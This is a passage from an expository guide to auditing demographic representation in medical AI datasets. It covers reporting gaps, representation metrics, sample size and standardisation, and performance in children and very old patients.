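Several teams have counted missing demographics across a whole field. The COVID-19 review drew its 192 datasets from published articles and Google Dataset Search. *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* (D'Amiano, Cheunkarndee and colleagues, 2025) covers 118 cancer studies from 2016 to 2021. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) covers 268 studies published in 15 leading eye journals between June 2020 and June 2023. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies that tested 252 radiology products already on the market.

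| What the reviewers read | Gave age | Gave sex | Gave race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 COVID-19 datasets | 43% | Under 25% | Under 25% |
| 118 oncology AI studies | 58% | 51% | 5% |
| 268 ophthalmology AI studies | Not counted | 46% | 36% |
| 545 studies of radiology products | 14% | 81% | 8% |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the teams used different rules. D'Amiano and colleagues accepted any information about age, whereas Walston and colleagues required patient numbers for at least two age groups, so a study that gave only a mean age would count as reporting age in the first review but not in the second. Walston and colleagues also excluded single-sex studies, such as those of the prostate, from the figure for sex. Reporting of race and ethnicity was low under every rule. Country of origin was missing from 52% of the COVID-19 datasets, although a curator could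 state it in one line.

Race data may be of little use even when a study reports it. Two of the six oncology studies that reported race used only the categories "White" and "non-White". For another of the six, with 963 patients, D'Amiano and colleagues list zero Hispanic and zero Asian patients, which can mean either that there were none or that nobody offered those categories. Of the 41 ophthalmology studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health that reported race, only seven explained how the researchers had determined it. Singhal and colleagues found that only seven of 24 public Alzheimer's datasets reported any Black participants, and that in nine of the 24 more than 80% of participants were White.

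Reporting shows little sign of steady improvement. The share of ophthalmology studies that reported race, ethnicity or ancestry was 46% in 2020, 24% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 35% in 2023.

Erdman and colleagues found that 39 of 46 papers from a medical imaging conference did not report patients' ages, although only 22 of the 62 public datasets that the papers cited lacked ages. Many of the researchers could therefore have reported ages from data they already had. The datasets themselves also have large gaps. In a later review of more than 200 public imaging datasets, a third of the images had no age information, according to Cincinnati Children's in *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026).

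### What companies disclose about their products

A hospital that buys a tool usually cannot see the training data and has to rely on public documents, such as the summary that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes for each device. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a 2024 review of the summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Of these summaries, 77.9% gave no demographic data, 3.6% gave race or ethnicity, and 0.9% gave socioeconomic status. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* adds that 46.1% gave detailed performance data. The FDA has now authorised 1,357 AI devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, so the review covers only about half of them.

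More recent devices may come with fuller documents. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024; 43.5% of their summaries reported sex and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. Some of the difference between 3.6% and 15.5% could come from the counting rules, since reviewers disagree a good deal about what counts as disclosure. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of devices had no reported demographics for the study population, but notes that a summary may omit information that the company gave the FDA. A gap in the public document is therefore a reason to ask the company, which may have the numbers.

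Disclosure is poor elsewhere too. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that no product approved in Japan had documents giving results by age, sex or ethnicity. According to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Study flags evidence gaps in AI eye imaging devices*, a review of 36 eye-imaging tools approved in Europe, Australia or the US found that companies disclosed little about the age, gender and ethnicity of patients in the training data.

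A buyer can also turn to published studies of a product, but these seldom report results by subgroup. Of the 545 studies that Walston and colleagues collected, 392 gave the number of patients by age, sex or race, but only 77 gave both the numbers and the product's results for those groups. Eight gave both for race or ethnicity. Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-funded ones were significantly more likely to give subgroup results.

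Walston and colleagues use a formula for the lowest possible sensitivity in a subgroup when a study gives only an overall figure. If overall sensitivity is S and the subgroup makes up a share x of the cases, the subgroup's sensitivity is at least 1 − (1 − S)/x, which is its value if every case the model missed belonged to that subgroup. In studies of one chest X-ray product, average sensitivity was 84% and women made up 47% of patients, so sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%, assuming the disease is equally common in both sexes. For a subgroup that makes up 14% of cases, the typical share of Asian patients in these studies, an overall sensitivity of 85% is compatible with the model missing every case in that subgroup, though this is unlikely.

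Pooling the published studies would not always help. For tuberculosis products, Walston and colleagues calculated that a study needs about 139 cases of each sex to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. They judged that 14 of 21 datasets might be too small.

### Using models to find and fill in metadata

Reading hundreds of papers and data dictionaries is slow, so auditors would like a language model, a program that answers questions in ordinary text, to do it for them. In spring 2025, Singhal and colleagues asked five such models for Alzheimer's datasets and details of their participants, then followed the links and checked every entry. Of the 86 suggested datasets, 24 passed this check. The others included datasets on other conditions, outdated versions and websites that only host other people's data.

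DeepSeek found 20 of the 24 datasets, Perplexity eight, Gemini and Copilot five each, and ChatGPT two. These figures overstate the models' coverage, because the list of 24 came from the models' own suggestions, so a dataset that all five overlooked could not count as a miss. The models found famous datasets most reliably and often missed smaller and regional ones. This is a problem for an auditor trying to fill a gap, because the smaller datasets may include patients missing from the famous ones.

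The models did worse on the details. The demographic information they extracted was so often missing or wrong that the team extracted it by hand for all 24 datasets instead. Current models are far stronger than those of spring 2025, so an auditor today could reasonably have one do the first pass, quoting the source for each value, and then check a random sample by hand. If 50 sampled values contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 6%. The sample should include values the model marked as "not reported", because a model that overlooks a table in an appendix makes a dataset look worse documented than it is.

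A model can also estimate attributes that nobody recorded, which is called imputation. Gröger and colleagues combined 29 public dermatology datasets into an atlas of 1.1 million images, most of them without full demographics. Their system turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. The team used the images with known attributes to fit simple formulas that use these numbers to predict skin type, age, gender, body region and place of origin, then applied them to the remaining images. The share of images with a skin type rose by 97.1 percentage points, so nearly every skin type in the atlas is a prediction.

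The predictions were much better on familiar data than on new data. The team scored categories with F1, averaged over the categories, and age with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On held-back images from the atlas, the system scored 0.92 for gender, 0.57 for skin type and 0.74 for age. On PAD-UFES-20, a dataset it had not seen in training, it scored 0.77 for gender, 0.40 for age and 0.29 for skin type, where random guesses scored 0.20. On DDI, a second outside dataset, it scored 0.76 for skin type, compared with 0.38 for random guesses, but DDI has only three broad skin groups.

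The team offers two further checks, neither conclusive. On 150 cases, five dermatologists agreed with the system more than they agreed with one another, but this may just mean that the attributes are hard to judge from a photograph. The mix of patients also barely changed after imputation, with the share of children rising from 2.8% to 3.0%. The team takes this as evidence that the unlabelled images contain no extra diversity. But formulas fitted to the labelled images tend to reproduce the mix in those images, so the mix would probably have changed little even if the unlabelled images were more diverse. A stronger test would be to obtain the true ages for a random sample of the unlabelled images.

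Imputed values can give a rough idea of who is in a dataset, but they are poor for measuring performance gaps because mislabelled patients mix the groups. In the invented example, if three in ten of the patients a system labelled as group B actually belonged to group A, the 6-point gap in sensitivity would appear to be about 4 points. Auditors who impute values should therefore keep them in a separate column and calculate completeness from the recorded values alone.

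## Comparing the dataset with the patients it should represent

Of the 20,000 patients in the hospital's dataset, 300 (1.5%) are aged 85 or over. Whether that is too few depends on which patients the hospital will use the model on. The auditor therefore chooses a reference population, measures how much the dataset differs from it, and checks whether each subgroup has enough cases for a useful test.

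### Choosing the reference population

Researchers usually compare a dataset with the general population, the people who have the disease, or the patients of the hospital that will use the tool. They often choose the general population because census figures are free and detailed. But many diseases are more common in some groups than in others, so a group that is over-represented compared with the general population can be under-represented compared with the people who have the disease.

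The representation ratio is a subgroup's share of the dataset divided by its share of a reference population. Suppose that 16% of the patients in a dataset on multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, are Black. Black people made up 12.3% of the US population in the 2010 Census, which gives a ratio of 1.30 and suggests that the dataset has more than enough Black patients. But *Measuring representation in clinical trials* (Friedson, Humphreys and Cha, 2026) reports that they made up 21.3% of US myeloma cases from 2017 to 2021. With that figure, the ratio is 0.75, so the dataset has too few Black patients.

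Researchers have disagreed about whether to compare drug trials with the general population or with the people who have the disease. Buffenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Demographic recruitment bias of adults in United States randomized clinical trials*, found that Black people were over-represented, making up 17.0% of participants but 12.3% of the Census population. Gimmen, Taparra and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting equitable patient representation in therapeutic clinical trials*, replied that this comparison ignores how common each disease is in each group, and therefore who needs the treatment. They added that reports of over-representation could make future recruitment worse. *Underrepresentation of ethnic minorities in UK COVID-19 trials* makes a similar point about Britain, where COVID-19 affected ethnic minorities disproportionately, so a treatment trial could match the census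 and still include too few of them.

People with the disease are the right reference population for a tool that helps doctors choose a treatment, but a tool that looks for the disease in everybody who comes in needs a broader one. The X-ray model will run on every adult who has a chest X-ray at the hospital, most of whom will not have the condition. Its reference population is therefore all of those adults, and the best available stand-in is everyone who had a chest X-ray there in the past year. Rivelli, Lefaiver and colleagues (2024), in *A novel approach to assessing disparity in representativeness of clinical trial participants*, similarly compared 4,537 trial participants in one health system with 195,726 patients under the care of the doctors running the trials.

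In the example, suppose that patients aged 85 or over are 6% of the adults who had a chest X-ray at the hospital last year, but 1.8% of the city's adults. Their representation ratio is 0.25 against the hospital's patients and 0.83 against the city. An auditor who used the census would probably see no problem. Comparing the dataset with the hospital's patients has a drawback too, because it leaves out people who never reach the hospital. Comparing the hospital's patients with the city's population can reveal poor access to care, but not whether the dataset fits the model's users.

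Some tools have several plausible reference populations. *Attrition and representativeness in development and validation of online symptom checkers* compares users of an online questionnaire about joint problems with patients from general practices, regional rheumatology clinics and a university clinic. Erdman and colleagues likewise compared children's share of public imaging data with both their share of US imaging examinations and their share of national populations.

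If nobody has counted the people with a disease by age, the auditor can estimate each age group's share of patients. *Participation of Older Adults in Clinical Trials for New Drug Applications* describes multiplying the percentage of each age group with the disease by the number of people of that age in the census, then dividing the result by the estimated number of patients of all ages.

Small errors in the reference can change the result of a comparison. Friedson and colleagues tested whether each of several hundred US cancer trials differed significantly from the patients in a national cancer database, then repeated the test with the reference share moved up or down. A shift of 5 percentage points changed the result for sex in 24% of trials, for ethnicity in 40% and for race in just under a third. Differences of that size are realistic. For example, Black patients' share of triple-negative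 breast cancer is 4.4 points higher than their share of all breast cancer. An auditor can also move the reference a few points and see whether the result holds. It does in the X-ray example, where the ratio would be 0.38 if the oldest patients were 4% of users instead of 6%, and 0.19 if they were 8%.

### Measuring the difference

People who study drug and device trials call the representation ratio the participation-to-prevalence ratio, because they normally divide by a group's share of the people with the disease. *Reporting of Study Participant Demographic Characteristics and Demographic Representation*, a study of cancer drugs, and *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* both count a ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 as adequate. Some researchers use the same name but divide by census shares, as in *Are older adult research participants representative of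 the general population*, so anyone comparing published ratios should check the denominator. The limits of 0.8 and 1.2 are conventions and don't mark where a model starts to fail.

Dividing each group's share of the dataset by its share of the population can reveal gaps that a general description misses. In Cosmos, a database of health records from about 298 million US patients, 4.85% of patients are Asian, compared with 8.56% of people in the Census, a ratio of 0.57. The ratio for American Indian or Alaska Native patients is 0.42, although *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* describes the database's mix of patients as similar to the Census. Part of the shortfall may come from how hospitals record race, since 12.64% of patients in Cosmos are recorded as "Other", compared with 2.18% in the Census.

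The ratio works badly for large groups. If a group is 90% of the reference population and 98% of the dataset, its ratio is 1.09, which looks fine, although everyone else's share has fallen from 10% to 2%. Log disparity, a measure from Qi, Cahan and colleagues, in *Quantifying representativeness in randomized clinical trials using machine learning fairness metrics*, avoids this by comparing odds. If d is the subgroup's share of the dataset and r is its share of the reference population, then:

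log disparity = ln [ (d ÷ (1 − d)) ÷ (r ÷ (1 − r)) ]

A value of 0 is a perfect match, and a negative value means the dataset has too few of the subgroup. The large group scores 1.69 and the remaining 10% score −1.69, so an auditor can see the problem by checking either group. The log disparity for patients aged 85 or over in the X-ray dataset is −1.43. If the dataset were a sample of the hospital's current patients, someone aged 85 or over would be about a quarter as likely to be in it as a younger adult.

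Both measures describe one subgroup at a time. For a single figure covering a whole attribute, Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, used the Jensen-Shannon distance. Let S(x) be the share of the dataset in category x, T(x) the share of the reference population, and M(x) the average of the two. Then:

D(S, M) = Σ S(x) log₂ [ S(x) ÷ M(x) ]

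distance = √[ ½ D(S, M) + ½ D(T, M) ]

The sum runs over all categories, such as age bands. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. Auditors can also use such distances to detect change over time.

Whitney and colleagues applied this distance measure to a collection of medical images from more than 55,000 patients. They compared all the patients with the 2020 Census, and the patients with COVID-19 with national case counts. The national counts were missing race for over 30% of cases and ethnicity for over 40%, so part of the distance came from gaps in the reference data. An auditor should therefore check the reference data for completeness as well as the dataset.

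A single distance can hide a serious shortage in a small subgroup. With two age bands, under 85 and 85 or over, the distance between the X-ray dataset and the hospital's patients is only 0.10, although the dataset has a quarter of the oldest patients it should have. The treatment of empty categories matters even more. Whitney and colleagues summed only over categories with patients in both distributions. Under that rule, a dataset with nobody aged 85 or over would have a distance of 0.03 and look closer to the hospital's patients than the real dataset does. Including the empty category raises the distance to 0.18.

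The distance also doesn't depend on the number of patients. In *Beyond demographic tables*, Gregório, Lemanska and colleagues (2026) converted the distance into a score, averaged over seven attributes such as age, gender and language, where 100% is a perfect match. They simulated 100 small trials, each drawing 26 to 84 intensive-care patients without sepsis, and compared each trial with 1,315 patients who had sepsis. The scores ranged from 82% to 92%, and larger trials did not score higher. A dataset of 26 patients can therefore match its reference population well but be far too small to show how a model performs on any subgroup.

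Diversity scores have a different weakness. A common one is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the dataset. It is highest when all the groups are the same size, whatever their shares in the reference population. With the two age bands, the hospital's patients score 0.33, while a dataset in which half the patients are aged 85 or over gets the maximum of 1, although no general hospital has that mix of patients. The score also doesn't depend on which group is which, so a dataset with 1.5% of its patients aged 85 or over scores the same as one with 98.5%. Entropy can still help a developer who wants plenty of examples from every group. Whitney and colleagues distinguish that aim, covering the range of possible patients, from matching a population.

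### Having enough cases to test

The Wilson interval of about 30% to 75% for the oldest patients comes from this formula, where p is the measured sensitivity, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Only patients with the condition count towards n, so the other 285 patients aged 85 or over don't narrow the confidence interval for sensitivity. They do help estimate specificity. If the model cleared 90% of them, the estimate would be accurate to within about 3.5 points.

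To plan a test, the auditor can use a simpler formula: the number of cases needed is about 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m², where p is the expected sensitivity and m is the margin of error. With a sensitivity near 50%, as here, an estimate within 5 points needs 385 cases. Because 5% of patients have the condition, the auditor needs about 7,700 patients aged 85 or over. An estimate within 10 points needs 97 cases, or about 1,940 patients.

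These numbers are largely unrelated to proportional representation. The table compares the current dataset with one of the same size that matches the hospital's patients, and with one that adds enough of the oldest patients for a precise test. The margins come from the simpler formula.

| Dataset | Patients aged 85 or over | Share | Representation ratio | Cases | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
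| As it is | 300 of 20,000 | 1.5% | 0.25 | 15 | 25 points |
| Proportional | 1,200 of 20,000 | 6% | 1.0 | 60 | 13 points |
| Enough cases | 7,700 of 27,400 | 28% | 4.7 | 385 | 5 points |

Even a perfectly proportional dataset would leave the sensitivity uncertain by 13 points either way. A proportional dataset with 7,700 of the oldest patients would need about 128,000 patients in all, which would take about 45 years to collect at the rate this hospital built its dataset. Conversely, an underrepresented subgroup with a ratio of 0.25 could have 750 cases in a dataset of a million patients, which is plenty. Proportional representation and enough cases are therefore separate targets, and the auditor should report both.

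As Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN*, how precisely a gap in sensitivity can be measured depends on the number of cases in the smaller group. Here nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 15 older patients, so doubling the 985 younger cases would barely improve the estimate.

As with images, the auditor should also count how many patients the cases come from. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes an audit of a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital. The two smallest racial groups in its sensitivity comparison had 43 and 31 readmissions, from only 38 and 24 people. The audit's verdicts were also fragile near the pass mark. Running the same models with different numerical settings changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval included the pass mark, but none of the other 43.

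Auditors often merge subgroups that are too small to test. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, describe an earlier audit of their own, of a COVID-19 risk model, in which they had to put everyone who was neither White nor Black into one category. Their newer method calculates a subgroup's miss rate as:

miss rate in subgroup = overall miss rate × (subgroup's share of missed cases ÷ subgroup's share of all cases)

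For the oldest patients this is 10.5% × (6.67% ÷ 1.5%), or 47%, the same as counting 7 missed cases out of 15. The gain comes from estimating the two shares with statistical models fitted to many more patients, including patients from the same health system whom the risk model never scored. In simulations this gave estimates for groups too small for the older method. It assumes that a patient's group adds no information about their risk beyond the other recorded facts. The estimates held up in simulations where that was false, but an auditor in a real hospital would still want to confirm the result on more cases.

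### Standardising by age and sex

If the dataset has the wrong mix of patients, the auditor can use standardisation to estimate what the average would be with the right mix. This means calculating the rate in each subgroup and then averaging the rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the reference population. If rₛ is the rate in subgroup s and wₛ is its weight, the standardised rate is Σ wₛ × rₛ.

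The dataset's overall sensitivity was 89.5%, with patients aged 85 or over making up 1.5% of cases. Among the hospital's current patients, they would make up 6% of cases if the condition were equally common at every age. The standardised sensitivity is then 0.94 × 90.1% + 0.06 × 53.3%, or 87.8%. If the condition were twice as common in patients aged 85 or over, they would make up 11% of cases and the standardised sensitivity would be 85.9%. Standardisation corrects the average, but the 53.3% sensitivity in the oldest patients is still estimated from 15 cases.

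The same method helps to explain why datasets differ. Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues (2025), in *Apples-to-Apples*, compared ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health, with the 223,413 images in CheXpert's training set, which come from Stanford. CheXpert's patients are much older:

| Age | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 4.7% | Under 0.1% |
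| 18 to 39 | 27.4% | 14.1% |
| 40 to 59 | 43.8% | 31.0% |
| 60 to 79 | 23.1% | 38.9% |
| 80 or over | 1.0% | 16.0% |

The datasets also differ in how common each label is. Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) is marked on 40.0% of CheXpert images and 11.9% of ChestX-ray14 images. Badawy and colleagues calculated how common five findings were in each age and sex group in CheXpert, then averaged the rates using ChestX-ray14's mix of ages and sexes. This lowered CheXpert's effusion rate to 31.1%, closing about a third of the gap. Across the five findings, age and sex explained about 25% to 40% of the difference. The rest probably reflects sicker patients at Stanford and differences in how the X-rays were taken and in the labelling software.

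The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's table of confidence intervals gives the standardised effusion figure as 39.2%, not 31.1%. If 39.2% is right, age and sex explain almost nothing. MIMIC-CXR allows a rough check. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) found effusion on 17.2% of MIMIC-CXR images from patients under 60 and 29.8% of those from patients aged 60 or over. If age mattered as much in CheXpert, switching to ChestX-ray14's younger patients would lower the effusion rate by about 4 to 6 percentage points. That is between the 9-point and 1-point reductions implied by the paper's two figures, although using only two age bands probably understates the effect. Badawy and colleagues used only public metadata and a spreadsheet, so an auditor who needs the exact figure can redo the calculation.

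Standardisation also can't make up for a subgroup with no data. ChestX-ray14 has 5,241 images of patients under 18, but CheXpert has only three, all of girls, so it provides no rate for boys.

### How public chest X-ray datasets differ

Developers often combine or compare public collections, so differences between their patients matter. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* lists average patient ages of 46 in ChestX-ray14, 56 in the Spanish collection PadChest, 60 in CheXpert and 66 in UKA-CXR. The average is 4 in Pedi-CXR, a collection of children's X-rays.

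The age mix also changes when researchers select images. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* kept only X-rays taken from behind, which usually requires the patient to stand, and then reduced the number of images with the more common labels. This cut CheXpert from about 224,000 images to 14,180 and raised the share from patients under 40 from about 14% to 19%, probably because many frail patients cannot stand. In the reduced version of PadChest, 62.6% of images came from patients over 65, which is surprisingly high for a collection with an average age of 56. An auditor should recount the subgroups after every filter, because the documentation usually describes the full dataset.

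The same paper trained a model on each of three datasets and compared its AUROC by age. Patients aged 40 to 64 had the highest AUROC in all three. In ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert they were also the largest group, and the paper concludes that performance closely follows each group's share of the data. PadChest does not fit that conclusion, because it has twice as many images from patients over 65 as from those aged 40 to 64, but the AUROC was 0.82 for the older group and 0.97 for the younger one. Older patients' X-rays may be harder to read, since they more often show several problems at once. The results for the smallest groups are also uncertain because only about 130 PadChest test images, covering six labels, came from patients under 40.

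Pooling datasets to add older patients can create a new problem if most of those patients come from one hospital. If a developer pooled ChestX-ray14 with CheXpert, about 97% of the images from patients aged 80 or over would come from Stanford, where CheXpert was collected. A model trained to guess which of four collections an image came from was right about 98% of the time, when random guessing would give 25%. A model trained on the pooled data could therefore learn to recognise Stanford's images and predict effusion more often for them, because effusion is more common in Stanford's data. An auditor could not then separate the effect of old age from the effect of the hospital. Counting each subgroup by source, as well as in total, shows this imbalance before training starts.

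## Checking age

Hospitals record age for almost every patient, so it is one of the easiest attributes to check, but it's easy to use age groups that are too broad. Anatomy, disease rates, normal test results and treatment all change with age, so recognising the same disease can be a different task in a baby, a 40-year-old and a 90-year-old.

### What changes with age

Anatomy changes fastest in childhood. A healthy child's heart takes up more of the chest than a healthy adult's, so radiologists allow a higher ratio of heart width to chest width before they call a child's heart enlarged. Bone marrow and the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, also look different at different ages, according to *Current State and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology*. Children's images also differ because hospitals use less radiation on them, which makes X-rays and CT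 scans noisier, and often shorten MRI scans to avoid sedation.

Disease becomes more common with age. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* found an enlarged heart on 15.3% of MIMIC-CXR images from patients under 60 and on 24.0% of those from patients aged 60 or over. Normal values also change with age. A resting heart rate of 140 is normal in a newborn but alarming in an adult.

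Age can affect a model's accuracy when the outcome it predicts depends on treatment decisions. *Developing a new albuminuria-free risk prediction equation for kidney failure* defined kidney failure as starting dialysis or having a transplant. The equation overestimated this risk in patients over 80, who receive these treatments less often, although the absolute error was small. Some of these patients probably die of another illness first or decide against dialysis, so the outcome means something slightly different at that age.

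### How few children are in public imaging datasets

The largest count of children in public imaging datasets appeared in *Nature Health* in April 2026. Stanley Hua of the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto led it, and it is the published version of the preprint by Erdman and colleagues. According to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, Hua and colleagues reviewed 203 datasets. Of these, 33% lacked patients' ages. The 135 with usable ages covered 512,608 patients, of whom 6,026 (1.2%) were children, and only five datasets were exclusively of children. (The 33% refers to datasets; Cincinnati Children’s describes it as a third of the images.)

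The figures changed between versions, so anyone quoting them should say which version they come from:

| | Preprint, June 2025 | Preprint, October 2025 | *Nature Health*, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets reviewed | 181 | 180 | 203 |
| Datasets with usable ages | 116 | 117 | 135 |
| Children among the patients | About 4,600 of 489,000 | 4,558 of 489,743 | 6,026 of 512,608 |
| Adult X-rays for each child's X-ray | 47 | 47 | 128 |
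| Adult CT scans for each child's scan | 302 | 302 | 317 |
| Adult MRI scans for each child's scan | 295 | 295 | 298 |

Children's share of patients barely changed, but the ratio for X-rays nearly tripled. That ratio probably depends heavily on a few datasets. In the October version, Erdman and colleagues traced 70% of the children's X-rays to a single collection of hand X-rays made for estimating bone age, which a developer of a chest X-ray model could not have used.

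Children make up about 22% of the US population but only about 4% of imaging examinations, so their representation ratio is roughly 0.05 against the population and 0.3 against patients who are scanned. The second comparison is fairer, and children are still badly under-represented by that measure. Cancer datasets, which contain mostly adults, do not explain the shortage, because leaving them out of the October count raised children's share only from 0.9% to 1.1%. But the count covers only data that anyone can download without applying for permission. This excluded most of the childhood cancer collections in one large archive, and hospitals and companies may hold many more children's images privately.

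### Adult-trained models on healthy children

Hua and colleagues also trained models to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on four large public collections of chest X-rays, almost all from adults. They then ran the models on X-rays of healthy children, so every child a model flagged was a false alarm.

Erdman and colleagues describe the method in the October preprint. Two of the adult collections came from the United States, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. The children, aged 0 to 10, were all patients at one Vietnamese hospital. The team set each model's decision threshold to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity on held-back data from the collection it was trained on.

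In the published results, false alarms were most common in children under two and fell steadily as age rose. In a post about the study at the preprint stage, the authors gave an error rate of up to 50% for ages 0 to 1. The October preprint reports a correlation of −0.928 between age in years and the false alarm rate, where −1 would be a perfect downward line. The correlation measures how regular the decline was, not how large, so a fall from 50% to 10% and a fall from 5% to 4% could produce the same figure.

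The youngest children still had high false alarm rates after the team adjusted the contrast of their X-rays to match adult images, so differences in contrast cannot easily explain the pattern. Differences between hospitals cannot easily explain it either, because all the children came from the same one. The most likely cause is that the models learned what a normal heart looks like in adults, which is the explanation the team had in mind when it designed the test.

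The same models showed no consistent age pattern among healthy adults, so an auditor who tested them only on adults would have found nothing wrong. The experiment does not show how many enlarged hearts the models would miss in sick children, and it includes nobody aged 11 to 17.

Other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond hearts and false alarms. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of adult-trained models on children. The models did worse on children than on adults, particularly on children under two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging*. The same article mentions a tuberculosis tool whose sensitivity in children was as low as 19%, meaning it missed up to about four in five cases.

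Erdman and colleagues cite a figure that only 17% of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration are labelled for use in children. Doctors may still use the others on children, as they often do with adult drugs. If a hospital buys a tool meant for adults, the auditor should ask whether anything stops it from running on a 15-year-old in the emergency department.

### How the oldest patients disappear from the data

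Privacy rules remove some detail about the oldest patients. Under the "safe harbor" method in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital that releases records without patients' identities must merge all ages over 89 into one category, "90 or older", which is called top-coding. Curators do this in different ways. In MIMIC-IV, a database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-CXR, everyone over 89 is listed as 91. In the older MIMIC-III, patients over 89 appear to be about 300 years old, so an auditor who deleted impossible ages as typing errors would delete all of them. Hospital staff can usually see the exact ages, so they can run the test themselves if the released data are too coarse.

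Researchers remove more detail when they choose wide age bands. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of chest X-ray models, divided patients into "young" and "old" at age 70, which put a 20-year-old and a 69-year-old in the same group.

Many older people never enter a study, because some cannot travel to appointments and trials often exclude people with several illnesses. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lists the ages of two groups of women with breast cancer, both from studies of chemotherapy before surgery. In the US group, most of whom came from the I-SPY 2 trial, 31 of 1,506 women (2%) were aged 70 or over, compared with 106 of 574 (18%) in the group from hospitals in Spain, Poland and Lithuania. The US scans are also older, so changes in treatment may explain part of the difference. Few datasets record frailty, so age is the nearest substitute,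 although a fit 85-year-old and a bedridden one may have little in common.

### How well models do on patients over 80

Several recent studies do report results for the oldest patients. The largest difference comes from *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026), which used data from the first six hours of intensive care to predict death within 30 days. It tested its model on 9,806 patients, 1,840 of them aged 80 or over. *Clinical risk prediction models for worsening heart failure events and all-cause mortality* covers deaths among adults with mild to moderate kidney disease, and *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* covers nursing-home residents' ability to perform everyday activities a year ahead. *Predicting mortality in critically ill patients* and *Development and validation of an online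 predictive model for biochemical recurrence*, which is about the return of prostate cancer after surgery, found the opposite pattern.

| What the model predicts | AUROC in the youngest band | AUROC in the oldest band |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days, intensive care | 0.955 (18 to 49) | 0.853 (80 or over) |
| Death within a year, kidney disease | 0.902 (18 to 49) | 0.808 (80 or over) |
| Everyday activities in a year, nursing home | 0.808 (under 60) | 0.717 (80 or over) |
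| Death, critical care with blood-salt measurements | 0.82 (under 50) | 0.88 (over 65) |
| Return of prostate cancer | 0.699 (65 to 69) | 0.805 (75 or over) |

In the three studies with a band for patients aged 80 or over, AUROC was about 0.1 lower in that band than in the youngest. The two exceptions to this pattern are weak evidence about very old patients. The critical-care study's top band starts at 65, so a decline after 80 might not be visible. The prostate result comes from a validation group with only 41 patients aged 75 or over.

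A model can have a lower AUROC in the oldest patients even if it had enough data on them, because AUROC depends on how different the patients are from one another. Among younger adults in intensive care, most are likely to survive and the few who die often look far sicker, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. Among patients over 80, many survivors are also very ill. Ismukhamedova and colleagues found that age was their model's most influential input, but age separates patients much less when they are all over 80.

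An auditor should therefore look at calibration as well. In the intensive-care study, the average predicted risk for patients aged 80 or over was within 0.3 percentage points of their 17.1% death rate, but the model was worse at picking out which of them would die. Even a good average can hide errors at the extremes. When the team ran its models on other hospitals' data, the average gaps were small, but the models overestimated risk by up to 16.7 percentage points among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk.

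To find out whether outcomes are harder to predict in the oldest patients, the auditor can compare the model with another predictor on the same patients, such as doctors' judgements or an existing risk score. If both do worse in patients over 80, adding more older patients to the training data may help little. If only the model does worse, the training data are a more likely cause.

False alarms can also rise with age. Imaging Technology News (2024) described a study that ran a commercial mammogram tool on scans from women without cancer. False alarms were significantly more likely at ages 71 to 80 and less likely at 41 to 50.

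### The MAMA-MIA audit

Sometimes a model does worst on young patients. This happened with the breast tumour model described earlier, which was trained on equal numbers of women from each age group. Its scans came from MAMA-MIA, a public collection that covers the 1,506 US women in the comparison above. Each tumour has one outline drawn by software and another approved or corrected by an expert. In *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) measured how much the software's outlines overlapped with the experts' and compared the results with that model's.

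| Age | Share of patients | Software's outlines | Model trained on equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 | 23.2% | 0.808 | 0.730 |
| 40 to 55 | 50.1% | 0.820 | 0.733 |
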